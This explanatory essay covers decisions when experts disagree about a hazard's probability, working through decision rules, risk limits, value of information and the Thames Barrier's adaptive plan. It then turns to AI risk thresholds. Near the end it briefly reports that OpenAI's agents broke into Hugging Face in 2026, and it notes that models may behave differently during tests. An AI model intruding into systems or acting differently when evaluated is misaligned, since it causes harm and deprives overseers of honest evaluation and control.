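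In its 2021 report, for example, the panel called it virtually certain that the sea would keep rising through this century. Under very high emissions, it gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, with medium confidence. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres (low confidence) could not be ruled out, because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets. In some models, tall Antarctic ice cliffs collapse under their own weight and speed up the loss of ice, but scientists have few observations to test this.

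The statement about 2 metres comes close to what the 1978 worst-case rule required of American environmental reviews, because it describes a grave outcome that no accepted model can quantify and labels the evidence as weak. An agency working under the 1986 rule might have left that outcome out. But a city planning a flood barrier would also want to know whether the chance of 2 metres is 1 in 20 or 1 in 2,000, and "low confidence" could describe either. Even the main range is only "likely", which means a chance of at least 66%, so the chance of a rise outside it could be up to one in three.

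Readers can also mistake low confidence for low probability. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, experts assessing two flame retardants made the related complaint that their questionnaire let them choose "very low confidence" but not "I don't know", a difference they considered very important.

Without fixed definitions like the panel's, specialists can disagree about what probability words mean even more than Kent's intelligence analysts did. Morgan reports that senior science advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on words proposed for its cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000, and some advisers' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely".

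A consensus can hide disagreement. Morgan, in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, reports that the panel's ranges may often be narrower than those that individual scientists give in private. He advises the panel to question its authors separately before they start on a joint statement. This would take little effort and would show how much of the final agreement came from the evidence and how much from the discussion.

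### What a report should show

A report on a disputed hazard should give each expert's estimate, the reasons for it, any combined figure and the formula used to calculate it. For the waste pond, the agency would publish the hydrologist's 8% and the consultant's 1%, along with their separate estimates for the liner and the groundwater. It could add that the arithmetic mean is 4.5% and the geometric mean of the odds is 2.9%. The choice of formula matters much less here than for the AI estimates because the two experts' estimates are closer together.

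A summary of experts' estimates most easily loses the reasons behind them. Morgan often brings to his interviews a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature. When an expert's answer conflicts with a published result, the colleague points this out. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the result and changes the answer. More often the expert knows the work but distrusts it, for instance because they doubt that the other group calibrated its instruments properly. Other researchers can check a doubt like this, but they can't do so from a probability alone.

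Lohn suggests also asking every expert how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An agency can ask these questions without adopting Dempster's rule or any other rule for combining estimates. The answers would show whether the consultant's 1% comes from good measurements of the rock or just from a lack of any sign of trouble.

With this information, readers can also revise the result themselves. If a later test showed that the consultant was right about the groundwater, the hydrologist's estimate would fall from 8% to 40% × 5% = 2%, and the gap between the two experts would shrink from a factor of eight to a factor of two. Readers given only the 4.5% average could not make this revision.

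## Which decision should follow from a wide range of probabilities?

An official who has every expert's estimate and reasoning still has to decide what to do. Suppose a harm would cost society $100 billion, and a $5 billion measure would eliminate the danger. The sceptics put the probability of the harm at 0.12% and the concerned experts at 20%, as in the 2023 project on AI risk. The comparison of cost and risk would be the same for a chemical that might ruin a region's groundwater.

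### Above or below 5%?

If the probability of the harm is p, doing nothing costs 100 × p on average, while prevention costs 5 whatever p is. Prevention is therefore cheaper on average if

p > 5/100 = 5%.

This is the break-even probability, the cost of prevention divided by the loss it avoids. As with the threshold for the safety law, the official only needs to know whether p is above or below it. The experts' disagreement matters only when prevention costs between 0.12 and 20.

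Experts may find it easier to say whether the probability is above or below 5% than to give a number. But an expert with strong views about the policy may be tempted to choose the answer that supports them. The official can reduce this temptation by collecting the estimates before telling the experts what prevention costs.

### Four rules for one interval

At a cost of 5, the two groups are on opposite sides of the break-even probability, so the official needs a decision rule.

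*Expected value* requires a single probability, so the decision depends on how the estimates are averaged, as it did for the $1 trillion safety law. The official should pay for prevention if they use the arithmetic mean, which is 10.06%, but not if they use the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 1.7%.

Under *maxmin expected utility*, the official works out each option's expected cost at every probability in the interval, then chooses the option whose highest expected cost is lowest. Prevention costs 5 at any probability. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 20 if the concerned experts are right, so the official prevents the harm. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gave the rule its mathematical foundation. An older rule from the statistician Abraham Wald ignores probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes, here 5 and 100. An official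 following Wald's rule would pay 99 to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of the harm, whereas one following maxmin expected utility would pay at most 20 in this example.

A *mixed rule*, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, counts both ends of the interval. If w is the weight on the worse end, the official should prevent the harm when

w × 20 + (1 − w) × 0.12 > 5,

which is true when w is above 4.88/19.88, or about 25%. The weight expresses how pessimistic the official wants to be, so no evidence about the hazard can show what it should be.

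*Minimax regret* comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Regret is the difference between the cost of the chosen option and the cost of the best option at the same probability. If the official prevents the harm and the sceptics are right, the regret is 5 − 0.12 = 4.88. If the official does nothing and the concerned experts are right, it is 20 − 5 = 15. The official chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is prevention.

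The rules disagree more when prevention costs 12.

| Rule | Prevention costs 5 | Prevention costs 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 10.06% | Prevent | Do nothing |
| Expected value at 1.7% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Maxmin expected utility | Prevent (5 against 20) | Prevent (12 against 20) |
| Mixed rule | Prevent if the worse end gets over 25% | Prevent if it gets over 60% |
| Minimax regret | Prevent (4.88 against 15) | Do nothing (11.88 against 8) |

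The maximum regrets are equal when prevention costs 10.06, so in this two-way choice, minimax regret gives the same answer as expected value at the midpoint of the interval. The minimax regret answer also depends on how the official measures regret. Savage compared outcomes rather than expected costs. By that measure, an official who pays 12 to prevent a harm that would not have occurred has a regret of 12, while one who does nothing and suffers the harm has a regret of 88. To minimize the maximum regret, the official should then prevent the harm.

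Minimizing maximum regret appeals to officials who expect an inquiry to ask later why they didn't choose something else. But adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones, even if the new option isn't chosen. Suppose the official could also build a vaccine factory for 14. It would prevent the harm and earn 50 in exports if the disease appeared, so its expected cost would be 13.94 at the low probability and 4 at the high one. The maximum regret of doing nothing rises from 8 to 16, because the factory would have been much better if the concerned experts were right. The factory's own maximum regret is 13.82, and the original measure's is still 11.88. The original measure now has the lowest maximum regret, so the official should buy it, although the same rule favored doing nothing before the factory was an option.

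### Why be cautious about an unknown probability?

Careful people sometimes judge each option by the worst probability in its range, though this may look like simple pessimism. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes situations in which many reasonable people deliberately depart from the standard theory of rational choice.

In one of his examples, urn A contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. A player wins $100 for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on urn A than on urn B.

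No single probability can explain this. Someone who prefers urn A whether betting on black or on red must think that black and red each have less than a 50% chance in urn B, but the two chances have to add up to 100%. A range of probabilities can explain the preference. If the player thinks the share of black balls could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, either bet on urn B is worth $30 at worst, while a bet on urn A is worth $50.

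Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions must choose as if applying the maxmin rule to some set of probabilities. One condition is that a player who is indifferent between two bets must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. The mixture can be a hedge. For example, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a 50% chance of winning whatever urn B contains. Another condition is that mixing each of two options with the same sure prize in the same proportion doesn't change which one the player prefers. The standard theory requires this for mixtures with any third bet, so it doesn't allow a player to prefer a hedge to two bets they like equally.

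In the version of the theorem that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989, as in the earlier one, the set of probabilities comes from the person's own preferences. The theorem doesn't specify which probabilities an official should include, so an official who uses the range of a panel's answers is making a further choice. If one more expert joined the panel and said 60%, that official would then have to be willing to pay up to 60 for prevention.

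It is also unclear how strong this kind of caution is. *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, reports an experiment in which aversion to unknown probabilities was only a secondary effect. Most choices were more consistent with treating the unknown colours as equally likely. Some people may also avoid urn B because they suspect that whoever filled it wants to win, which is a poor reason for caution about an aquifer.

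Caution can also be based on risk-avoidance, which means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes this from aversion to unknown probabilities. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of our harm is exactly 4%. The maxmin rule and expected value then both recommend doing nothing, because the expected loss from the harm is 4 and prevention means a certain loss of 5. A risk-avoiding official might still accept the loss of 5 to avoid a small chance of losing 100, as people do when they insure their houses. The paper argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for precaution. If so, a case for prevention need not depend on showing that experts don't know the probabilities.

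### Two bets that no one should refuse

Some philosophers reject probability intervals altogether as a guide for a perfectly rational person. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, imagines someone whose probability for rain tomorrow is an interval from 10% to 80%. She cares only about money, and she knows that she will get two offers in quick succession:

- Bet A: she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
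- Bet B: she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Bet A is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%. Her interval includes probabilities above and below each threshold, so many decision rules for intervals allow her to refuse either bet. But if she refuses both, she gives up a sure gain of $5, because taking both would win her $15 on one and lose her $10 on the other. If she had a single probability for rain, whatever its value, she would accept at least one of the bets.

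An agency could face the same kind of choice if nobody knew whether a chemical was moving north or south underground. Suppose a barrier on either side gains 15 if the chemical moves that way and loses 10 if it doesn't. If the agency considers each barrier separately and builds one only if it is worthwhile at every probability in the agency's interval, it will build neither, although building both guarantees a gain of 5.

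Elga considers several ways to defend the use of intervals. The bettor could bet as if the probability were the midpoint, 45%, but then she has little reason to give an interval. Refusing Bet A could narrow her interval so that she must accept Bet B, but then she would be changing her mind about the weather without new evidence. She could also plan to accept Bet B after refusing Bet A. Elga objects that Bet B offers her the same money whether she refused Bet A or was never offered it, so if money is all she cares about, her refusal shouldn't affect her choice.

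In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that his 2010 argument doesn't work against maxmin expected utility. Someone who uses that rule and looks ahead will see that if she accepts Bet A, she will also accept Bet B, because this turns a possible loss into a certain $5. If she refuses Bet A, she will refuse Bet B and gain nothing. She therefore accepts both. Sahlin and Weirich defended the rule in this way in *Unsharp sharpness*. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue more generally that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices.

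The maxmin rule has a different drawback, which Elga mentions in his correction. Someone who follows it will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose she can win $15 if a fair coin lands heads, and loses $10 if it lands tails. The bet is worth $2.50 on average, so she accepts it. Now suppose a friend offers to tell her, before she bets, whether the coin matches a ball drawn from an urn, where heads matches black and tails matches red. Between 10% and 80% of the balls in the urn are black.

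If the friend says they match, the chance of heads equals the unknown share of black balls, which could be as low as 10%. If the friend says they don't match, the chance equals the share of red balls, which could be as low as 20%. She would refuse the bet either way, and because she can foresee this, she would pay up to $2.50 to keep the friend quiet. An agency that follows the rule could have a similar reason to turn down a free study, which is a serious drawback when the main problem is a lack of evidence.

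### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers often express caution as a principle instead of a formula. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This principle doesn't settle our example, because whether spending 5 is "cost-effective" depends on the probability the experts disagree about.

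Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require action whenever nobody can rule out a serious harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a principle would forbid every option, because preventive measures carry risks too. For instance, a country that gives up nuclear power to avoid a meltdown may burn more coal, and the smoke will kill people. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear guidance only because people consider one risk and overlook the others.

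The philosopher Stephen Gardiner had a more limited version in mind in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Building on conditions that John Rawls had set out, he argued that choosing the option with the best worst outcome is reasonable when four things are true:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or have good reason to discount the ones they have.
2. They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
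3. The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.
4. The threats they consider are realistic.

If avoiding the risk costs 5, our example may meet the conditions. The probabilities are doubtful, the official can save at most 5 by taking the risk, and a loss of 100 might be unacceptable. If it costs 40, it is hard to claim that the official cares little about the possible saving. The fourth condition excludes barely conceivable disasters, but it reintroduces a rough judgment of likelihood, because someone has to decide whether a threat to which the sceptics assign a probability of 0.12% is realistic.

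*There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that people take precautions in many different ways, and that several practices from navigation together fit our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does. It also denies that anyone can rank precautionary principles from weak to strong. This is a good reason not to treat Gardiner's conditions as a definition of precaution, but the conditions can still describe one kind of case in which caution makes sense.

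His conditions also help show where precaution stops being useful. Suppose the preventive measure could cause a separate disaster that costs 100, and experts put the chance of this between 0% and 25%. Solar geoengineering, in which aircraft would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, raises this kind of problem because both severe warming and the attempt to stop it could be catastrophic.

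Wald's rule now gives an absurd answer. The worst outcome is a loss of 105 with prevention and 100 without it, so the official must do nothing, even if the chance that prevention goes wrong is one in a trillion. Maxmin expected utility also favors doing nothing, because the highest expected loss is 5 + 25 = 30 with prevention and 20 without it. If the experts lower their upper limit for the new danger from 25% to 10%, the highest expected loss with prevention falls to 15 and the decision reverses. The decision now depends on two upper limits, which may be the least reliable numbers in the analysis.

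Gardiner's principle does not apply here, because no option guarantees an acceptable minimum. An official can still compare the two dangers using expected value. Prevention is worthwhile if the chance of the original harm is more than five percentage points higher than the chance that prevention causes a disaster. A government that studies only the danger it wants to prevent cannot make this comparison, because it needs estimates of both. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argued that restrictions on AI would probably increase the risk.

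### When the average has no finite value

So far we have assumed that the size of the harm is fixed, but a disaster could be ten or even a hundred times worse than anyone expected.

Suppose a loss of 100 has a probability of 1.7%, and each loss ten times as large is a hundredth as likely. The expected loss is

1.7 + 0.17 + 0.017 + …,

which adds up to about 1.9. The larger disasters hardly matter. But if each loss ten times as large is only a tenth as likely, every size contributes the same amount:

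1.7 + 1.7 + 1.7 + ….

This sum grows without limit, so the expected loss has no finite value. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed, because probability falls too slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate policy might face this problem, a result he called the dismal theorem. Part of the argument is that limited data leave people unsure how far outcomes can stray from the average. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve. If scientists know its average and spread exactly, the next value has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of being more than four standard deviations above the average. If they know the average but have to estimate the spread from three measurements, the chance of exceeding the average by more than four times the estimated spread is about 1 in 70. More data would thin the tail, but it would always stay fatter than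 the bell curve's.

The argument also depends on how much people value what they lose. A loss measured in money can't exceed everything society has, but many economists assume that each further loss hurts more than the one before. With one common formula, the harm doubles every time consumption falls by half. If each halving is at least half as likely as the previous one, the expected harm is infinite. Strictly, Weitzman's theorem is that, under his assumptions, there is no limit to how much people should give up now for a small, guaranteed increase in consumption in a future that might be catastrophic.

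William Nordhaus, another economist who studied climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and people must be willing to pay without limit to avoid even a tiny chance of losing everything. Governments spend only modest sums on defence against asteroids, which could also end civilisation, and this suggests that people aren't willing to pay without limit. Nordhaus added that people can detect dangerous climate change and strengthen their policies before the worst happens.

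His reply is convincing against the infinite result, but it leaves a practical problem that Weitzman had also pointed out. An analyst can make the expected loss finite by setting a maximum loss, but the answer may then depend heavily on that maximum. In our fat-tailed example, the expected loss is 1.7 if the analyst counts only the loss of 100, 5.1 if the maximum is 10,000, and 8.5 if the maximum is 1,000,000. A measure that costs 5 is a bad purchase in the first case and a good one in the other two, even though the measure and the chance of the original harm are the same in all three.

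A fat tail also doesn't justify every precaution. At the sceptics' probability of 0.12%, each size of loss adds only $0.12 billion to the expected loss, so the analyst would have to count 42 sizes to justify spending $5 billion. The largest would be a loss of 10⁴³ billion dollars, which is meaningless. For such estimates, an analyst should report the expected loss under several assumed maximum losses, so that readers can see how much of it comes from disasters larger than any on record.

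### What the probabilities leave out

Experts can try to estimate the probability of a harm, but they have no special authority over how much risk other people should bear. Gardiner (2004) quotes the UN's climate panel, which wrote that decisions about what counts as dangerous climate change are "value judgments determined through socio-political processes". Three questions of this kind can change the answer in our example even if everyone agrees on the probability:

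- *Who bears the harm?* If a company would pay the 5 and a village would suffer the 100, the company saves money by doing nothing at any probability. A government that counts everyone's losses would reach a different decision.
- *Did they agree to it?* People may accept a danger at work that they would not accept from a neighbour's factory. If a government decides to count harm to people who never consented as twice as bad, the break-even probability falls from 5% to 5/200, or 2.5%.
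- *Can anyone reverse it?* If a clean-up could repair the damage for 40, the break-even probability would rise to 5/40, or 12.5%. An extinct species or a dead person has no such price.

Some regulators build these judgments into their limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that American oil and gas sites have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable.

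Keeping such judgments separate from the estimates prevents people from counting the same caution twice. Suppose an analyst believes the probability is 1.7% but reports 3% to be on the safe side. An official then lowers the threshold for action from 5% to 2.5% for the same reason. The measure passes, although it would have failed if only one of them had made an adjustment. Caution belongs in the threshold because an official can defend it there in public, whereas nobody can examine an adjustment hidden inside an estimate.

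### Limits on acceptable risk

Some regulators decide in advance how much risk they will accept, to avoid arguing about it in every case. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant's risk unacceptable if the chance of it killing a given member of the public is above 1 in 10,000 a year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means paying for further safety measures unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

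The gross disproportion standard favours safety more than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits does. If a regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it is more than three times the benefit, an operator would have to spend 5 to avoid any expected loss above about 1.67. In our example, even the geometric mean's 1.7% would then be enough to require prevention. Critics say that the standard is vague and can make people too cautious. The vagueness matters here because a regulator who allowed a ratio of only two would not require prevention at that probability.

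Aviation has a stricter numerical limit. In the United States, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. Murray and colleagues calculate that this is about once in 114,000 years for one aircraft that never stops flying. But 10,000 aircraft in constant use would reach a billion hours in about 11 years, so regulators can learn something from experience about whether engineers' calculations are right.

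Limits for accidents that kill many people vary far more than limits for individual deaths. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Part of this 100,000-fold difference is probably because the limits cover different things, since a national transport system has many more possible accidents than a single tunnel. Regulators also differ in how much worse they consider one large accident than many small ones. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths and 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

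A limit is easy to apply only if the whole range of estimates is on one side of it. If experts put a plant's yearly risk to a local resident between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000, the plant could be in any of the three British categories. The regulator has to say whether the limit applies to the average, the upper end or some other point in the range. Otherwise, the operator and its critics can each choose the number that supports their case.

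### A limit for AI

Koessler and colleagues propose that AI developers adopt limits of this kind, but use them cautiously. A company would first set the largest increase in risk it would accept, for example in the chance that criminals use its model to cause a certain amount of damage. It would then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that limit, and set its capability thresholds accordingly. In everyday decisions, it would still rely mainly on those thresholds, because tests of capability are more reliable than estimates of risk.

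Suppose a company will accept its model causing at most one additional biological attack every 10,000 years, and expects two groups a year to attempt one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 20,000. The company still has to find the test score that corresponds to that increase. If experts think the number of groups could be anywhere from one every five years to 20 a year, the permitted increase ranges from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200,000, so the company can't derive a precise capability threshold even from a precise limit on attacks.

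For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to inform its board or a regulator, who could have the power to stop a release. It might also have to run more tests with outside evaluators. This seems sensible while the estimates are so weak. But a limit should also keep companies from deciding what risk is acceptable after they see the results, as they are tempted to do, and a limit they can override is less useful for that.

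A firm limit has the opposite weakness, because it gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of an attack, so that no one can easily manipulate the overall estimate. They also warn against measuring a model's additional risk against what competitors are about to release. If every company did this, each could use the others to excuse its own recklessness.

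The proposal also leaves open how high the limit should be. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries. Shipping regulators instead used aviation to estimate how much benefit should justify the risk of one death, measuring benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since the developer's revenue may never reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

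Progress since 2024 has been limited. That year, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable, but the agreement let them define it by capabilities instead of probabilities. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues wrote that the companies' safety frameworks still set thresholds only for capabilities and not for the risk itself. The EU's Code of Practice also lets each developer set its own criteria. Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limits, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in a company's decisions.

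## When does it pay to wait, test or choose a plan that can be changed?

So far the official has had two choices, to buy the $5 billion preventive measure or to do nothing. They could also pay for research first, or buy something smaller that keeps both choices open.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the official thinks the two groups of experts are equally likely to be right. The sceptics put the risk at 0.12% and the concerned experts put it at 20%. Prevention costs $5 billion and doing nothing costs $10.06 billion on average, so without more information the official should prevent the harm.

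Now suppose a study could show which group is right before the official decides. If it is the sceptics, the official does nothing and faces an expected loss of 0.12. If it is the concerned experts, the official pays 5. The average cost is

(0.5 × 0.12) + (0.5 × 5) = 2.56.

This is $2.44 billion less than the cost of acting now, so the study is worth up to that amount. Decision analysts call this the value of perfect information.

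A study is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. If prevention cost less than 0.12 or more than 20, the study would have no value for this decision. An agency should therefore check the break-even probability before paying to settle the experts' dispute.

Real studies are also sometimes wrong, so the table shows what the study is worth if it identifies the right group only some of the time.

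| How often the study is right | Value, in $ billions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.44 |
| 90% | 1.45 |
| 80% | 0.45 |
| 75% or less | 0 |

If the study is right 75% of the time, a reassuring result would still leave a one in four chance that the concerned experts are right. The average probability of harm would then be just over 5%, so the official should buy the measure anyway, and the study couldn't change the decision.

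The harm may also occur before the study ends. If the concerned experts are right and a share f of the danger falls within that period, the average cost even with a perfect study is about 2.56 + 9.5f, which exceeds 5 when f is above roughly a quarter. So if the danger is spread evenly over 20 years, the researchers have about five years to finish.

A tracer test of the groundwater might come close to a perfect study for the hydrologist and the consultant. Nothing similar exists for AI risk. The best question the 2023 project found would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, so the official would get only a small fraction of the 2.44.

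### Testing a plan against thousands of futures

These calculations need a probability that each group is right, and the parties to a deeply uncertain decision may not agree on that either. In robust decision making, which Lempert and others at RAND developed, analysts start from a plan, look for the conditions under which it would fail, and only then ask how likely those conditions are.

David Groves and colleagues at RAND used the method in a study of the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people, for the federal Bureau of Reclamation and the states that share the water. It went roughly as follows:

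1. *List the options and define failure.* One kind of failure was that the surface of Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, would drop below 1,000 feet above sea level.
2. *Run the current plan through many futures.* The analysts had 1,959 possible sequences of river flow, taken from gauge records, tree rings and climate models. They combined these with six levels of demand and two sets of rules for operating the reservoirs, which made 23,508 futures.
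3. *Find what the failures have in common.* A computer searched the results for simple conditions that separated failures from successes. Lake Mead was mostly in trouble when the river averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million in its driest eight years. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land one foot deep.)
4. *Revise the plan.* The analysts added packages of measures such as saving water on farms, reusing waste water and removing salt. In the simulations, managers introduced a measure only when the state of the river called for it.
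5. *Compare what remains.* The packages made failures much less common but could not prevent them in the driest futures. Officials could then compare how much protection each package gave with what it cost.

The officials only had to decide whether a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet was likely enough to prepare for, which was much easier than agreeing on a probability for each of the 23,508 futures. There is now more evidence that it was, because the river has averaged little more than 12 million acre-feet since 2000. Lake Mead fell to about 1,040 feet in 2022.

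The share of futures in which a plan fails depends on which futures the analysts included, so it is not the plan's probability of failure. Only 112 of the 1,959 flow sequences came from climate models, while 1,244 came directly from tree rings. A plan that failed in every climate-model sequence and no others would fail in under 6% of all the sequences, even if the climate models were right.

The method also needs a trusted simulation of how actions affect outcomes, and enough options to make revising the plan worthwhile. Water managers have both. For AI, analysts could vary the inputs of a model like SaferAI's, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and look for the combinations that would justify a safeguard. They would still miss any failure that the model leaves out.

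### Starting from a best guess

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim proposed a different test, called information-gap theory. The analyst starts from a best estimate, sets a minimum acceptable result, and works out for each plan how wrong the estimate could be before the result drops below that minimum. The plan that tolerates the largest error is the most robust.

Suppose the official will accept an expected cost of up to 6. Prevention always costs 5, so it is acceptable whatever the probability is. Doing nothing is acceptable only if the probability is 6% or less. To someone who starts from the sceptics' 0.12%, doing nothing looks very robust, because it stays acceptable even if the estimate is 50 times too low, but for someone who starts from 20% it is already unacceptable.

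The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has objected that the theory searches only around an initial guess, although its supporters recommend it for situations in which that guess may be badly wrong. The example supports his objection, because the answer depends mostly on the initial guess. Supporters can rightly reply that it is still useful to know how large an error a plan can survive, but the official can already learn that from the 6% threshold, without a best guess.

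### London's flood defences

A plan can also set out how it will be revised. The best-known example is the plan for protecting London from the sea. When a storm pushes a high tide up the Thames, the Environment Agency closes the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river. The barrier will eventually be too low for the rising sea, but nobody knows when. The agency's first long-term strategy assumed that the sea would rise 90 centimetres by 2100 but could be adapted to a rise of up to 2.7 metres, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016).

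The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) rejects building for a high estimate straight away because this would be costly, harm the estuary and risk creating a "white elephant" if the danger grew more slowly than expected. Instead, the agency set out several sequences of smaller steps, which planners call adaptive pathways. One pathway was to improve the existing barrier, and another was to build a new one downstream. The two were identical until 2070, so the agency lost little by leaving the choice open.

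The agency watches ten indicators to know when to choose. They include the average sea level, the height of storm tides, the condition of the walls, how often the barrier closes each year, and how much people have built on the flood plain. For each step, planners estimate when the present defences will stop being good enough and count back by the time needed to plan and build the next ones. This decision point can be 20 years or more before the new structure is needed. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008), a conference paper on the method, adds that the decision point should allow for uncertainty, and that planners must review the whole plan if an indicator departs significantly from what they assumed.

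The number of times the Thames Barrier closes each year is a good example of a trigger. The Environment Agency planned for at most 50. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that if the barrier closes more often, engineers have too little time to maintain it and it becomes less reliable. Raising the walls upstream would let higher tides through safely, so the barrier would close less often. Brand and Haigh, who built a forecasting tool with the agency's staff, found that barriers like this one are now also closing in months when they used to stay open.

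### What the reviews changed

The agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. In 2021 it confirmed that the rise in sea level had accelerated over recent decades and that the defences were wearing out faster, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what changed as a result of the first full review:

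| | Plan of 2012 | Plan of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's replacement or upgrade | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Have it working | By 2070 | By 2070 |
| Tidal habitat expected to be lost | 1,200 hectares | 598 hectares |

The second row changed and the third did not because the agency still expected to need the new defences in 2070 but now allowed 30 years for approval, design and construction instead of 20. A trigger can therefore move because officials learn that the work will take longer, even without new information about the hazard. The last row shows a benefit of waiting. If the agency had replaced 1,200 hectares of habitat at the start, it would have created about twice as much as it now expects to need.

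Keeping the choice open also costs money, because until the agency picks an option, it needs rights to land for all of them, including the possible sites of a new barrier. Waiting can still be worthwhile. In the example of the two expert groups, suppose the official had to spend 0.5 now on land and designs to be able to wait for a perfect study. The total would be 0.5 + 2.56 = 3.06, still well below 5.

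The Environment Agency added a summary of its latest monitoring review, the fifteen-year one, to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page on 6 August 2026. The same month, the Financial Times reported that senior agency officials thought the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because frequent use was wearing it out, according to Rosanes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*. Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, adds that the newspaper expected closures to reach 50 a year by 2035. Replacement would cost at least £20 billion, according to the IET's *Thames Barrier may need 20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted*.

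If the officials are right and the work still takes 30 years, the agency should have chosen a replacement between 2020 and 2030. Even if the work takes only the 20 years that the agency allowed in 2012, it would have to choose one between 2030 and 2040. The barrier would also reach the limit of 50 closures 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. The agency could reduce closures sooner by no longer using the barrier against smaller river floods, as it intends to do, but this will increase flood risk in parts of west London unless other measures replace it.

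The adaptive plan may still have been a reasonable choice. A single large barrier designed in 2012 might have been wrong in other ways, and the monitoring did show that the defences were deteriorating. But the plan saves money only if the agency can still act after the signal, and here most of the lead time may have passed because the hazard moves by only millimetres a year.

### The same plan for AI

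AI developers make plans of this kind when they release a model to a few users first, monitor how people use it, or promise to pause if it reaches a stated level of danger. Such a plan prevents a catastrophe only if a warning comes before any irreversible harm, someone recognises it, and someone with the power to stop does so. Suppose the chances are 70% that a warning comes in time, 80% that people then recognise it, and 60% that they then act. The plan works with probability

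0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 34%.

If the concerned experts are right, the plan would cut the 20% chance of harm to about 13%. It fails two times in three, even though none of its three steps looks hopeless.

A staged release is best at revealing common problems. If one user in a million would cause a disaster, a trial with 10,000 users has a 99% chance of including no such user. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

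AI developers also have no equivalent of a tide gauge. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical in cybersecurity, so real harm came before the highest trigger was reached. Capabilities can also grow between tests, and a model may behave differently during a test. The Thames planners count back 20 or 30 years from the date they need new defences. An AI developer may have only months, too little time to invent a missing safeguard. It would need the safeguard ready before the trigger is reached, much as the agency must secure its land before it knows which barrier to build.

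A stated trigger did lead to action that August, when OpenAI paused some work on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. A trigger with a safety margin should work this way, prompting action before there is proof of danger. Releasing the model in September was consistent with the commitment, which was to have safeguards, but the same company set the trigger, measured the risk and decided when the danger had passed.

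Anthropic weakened a commitment of this kind, a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

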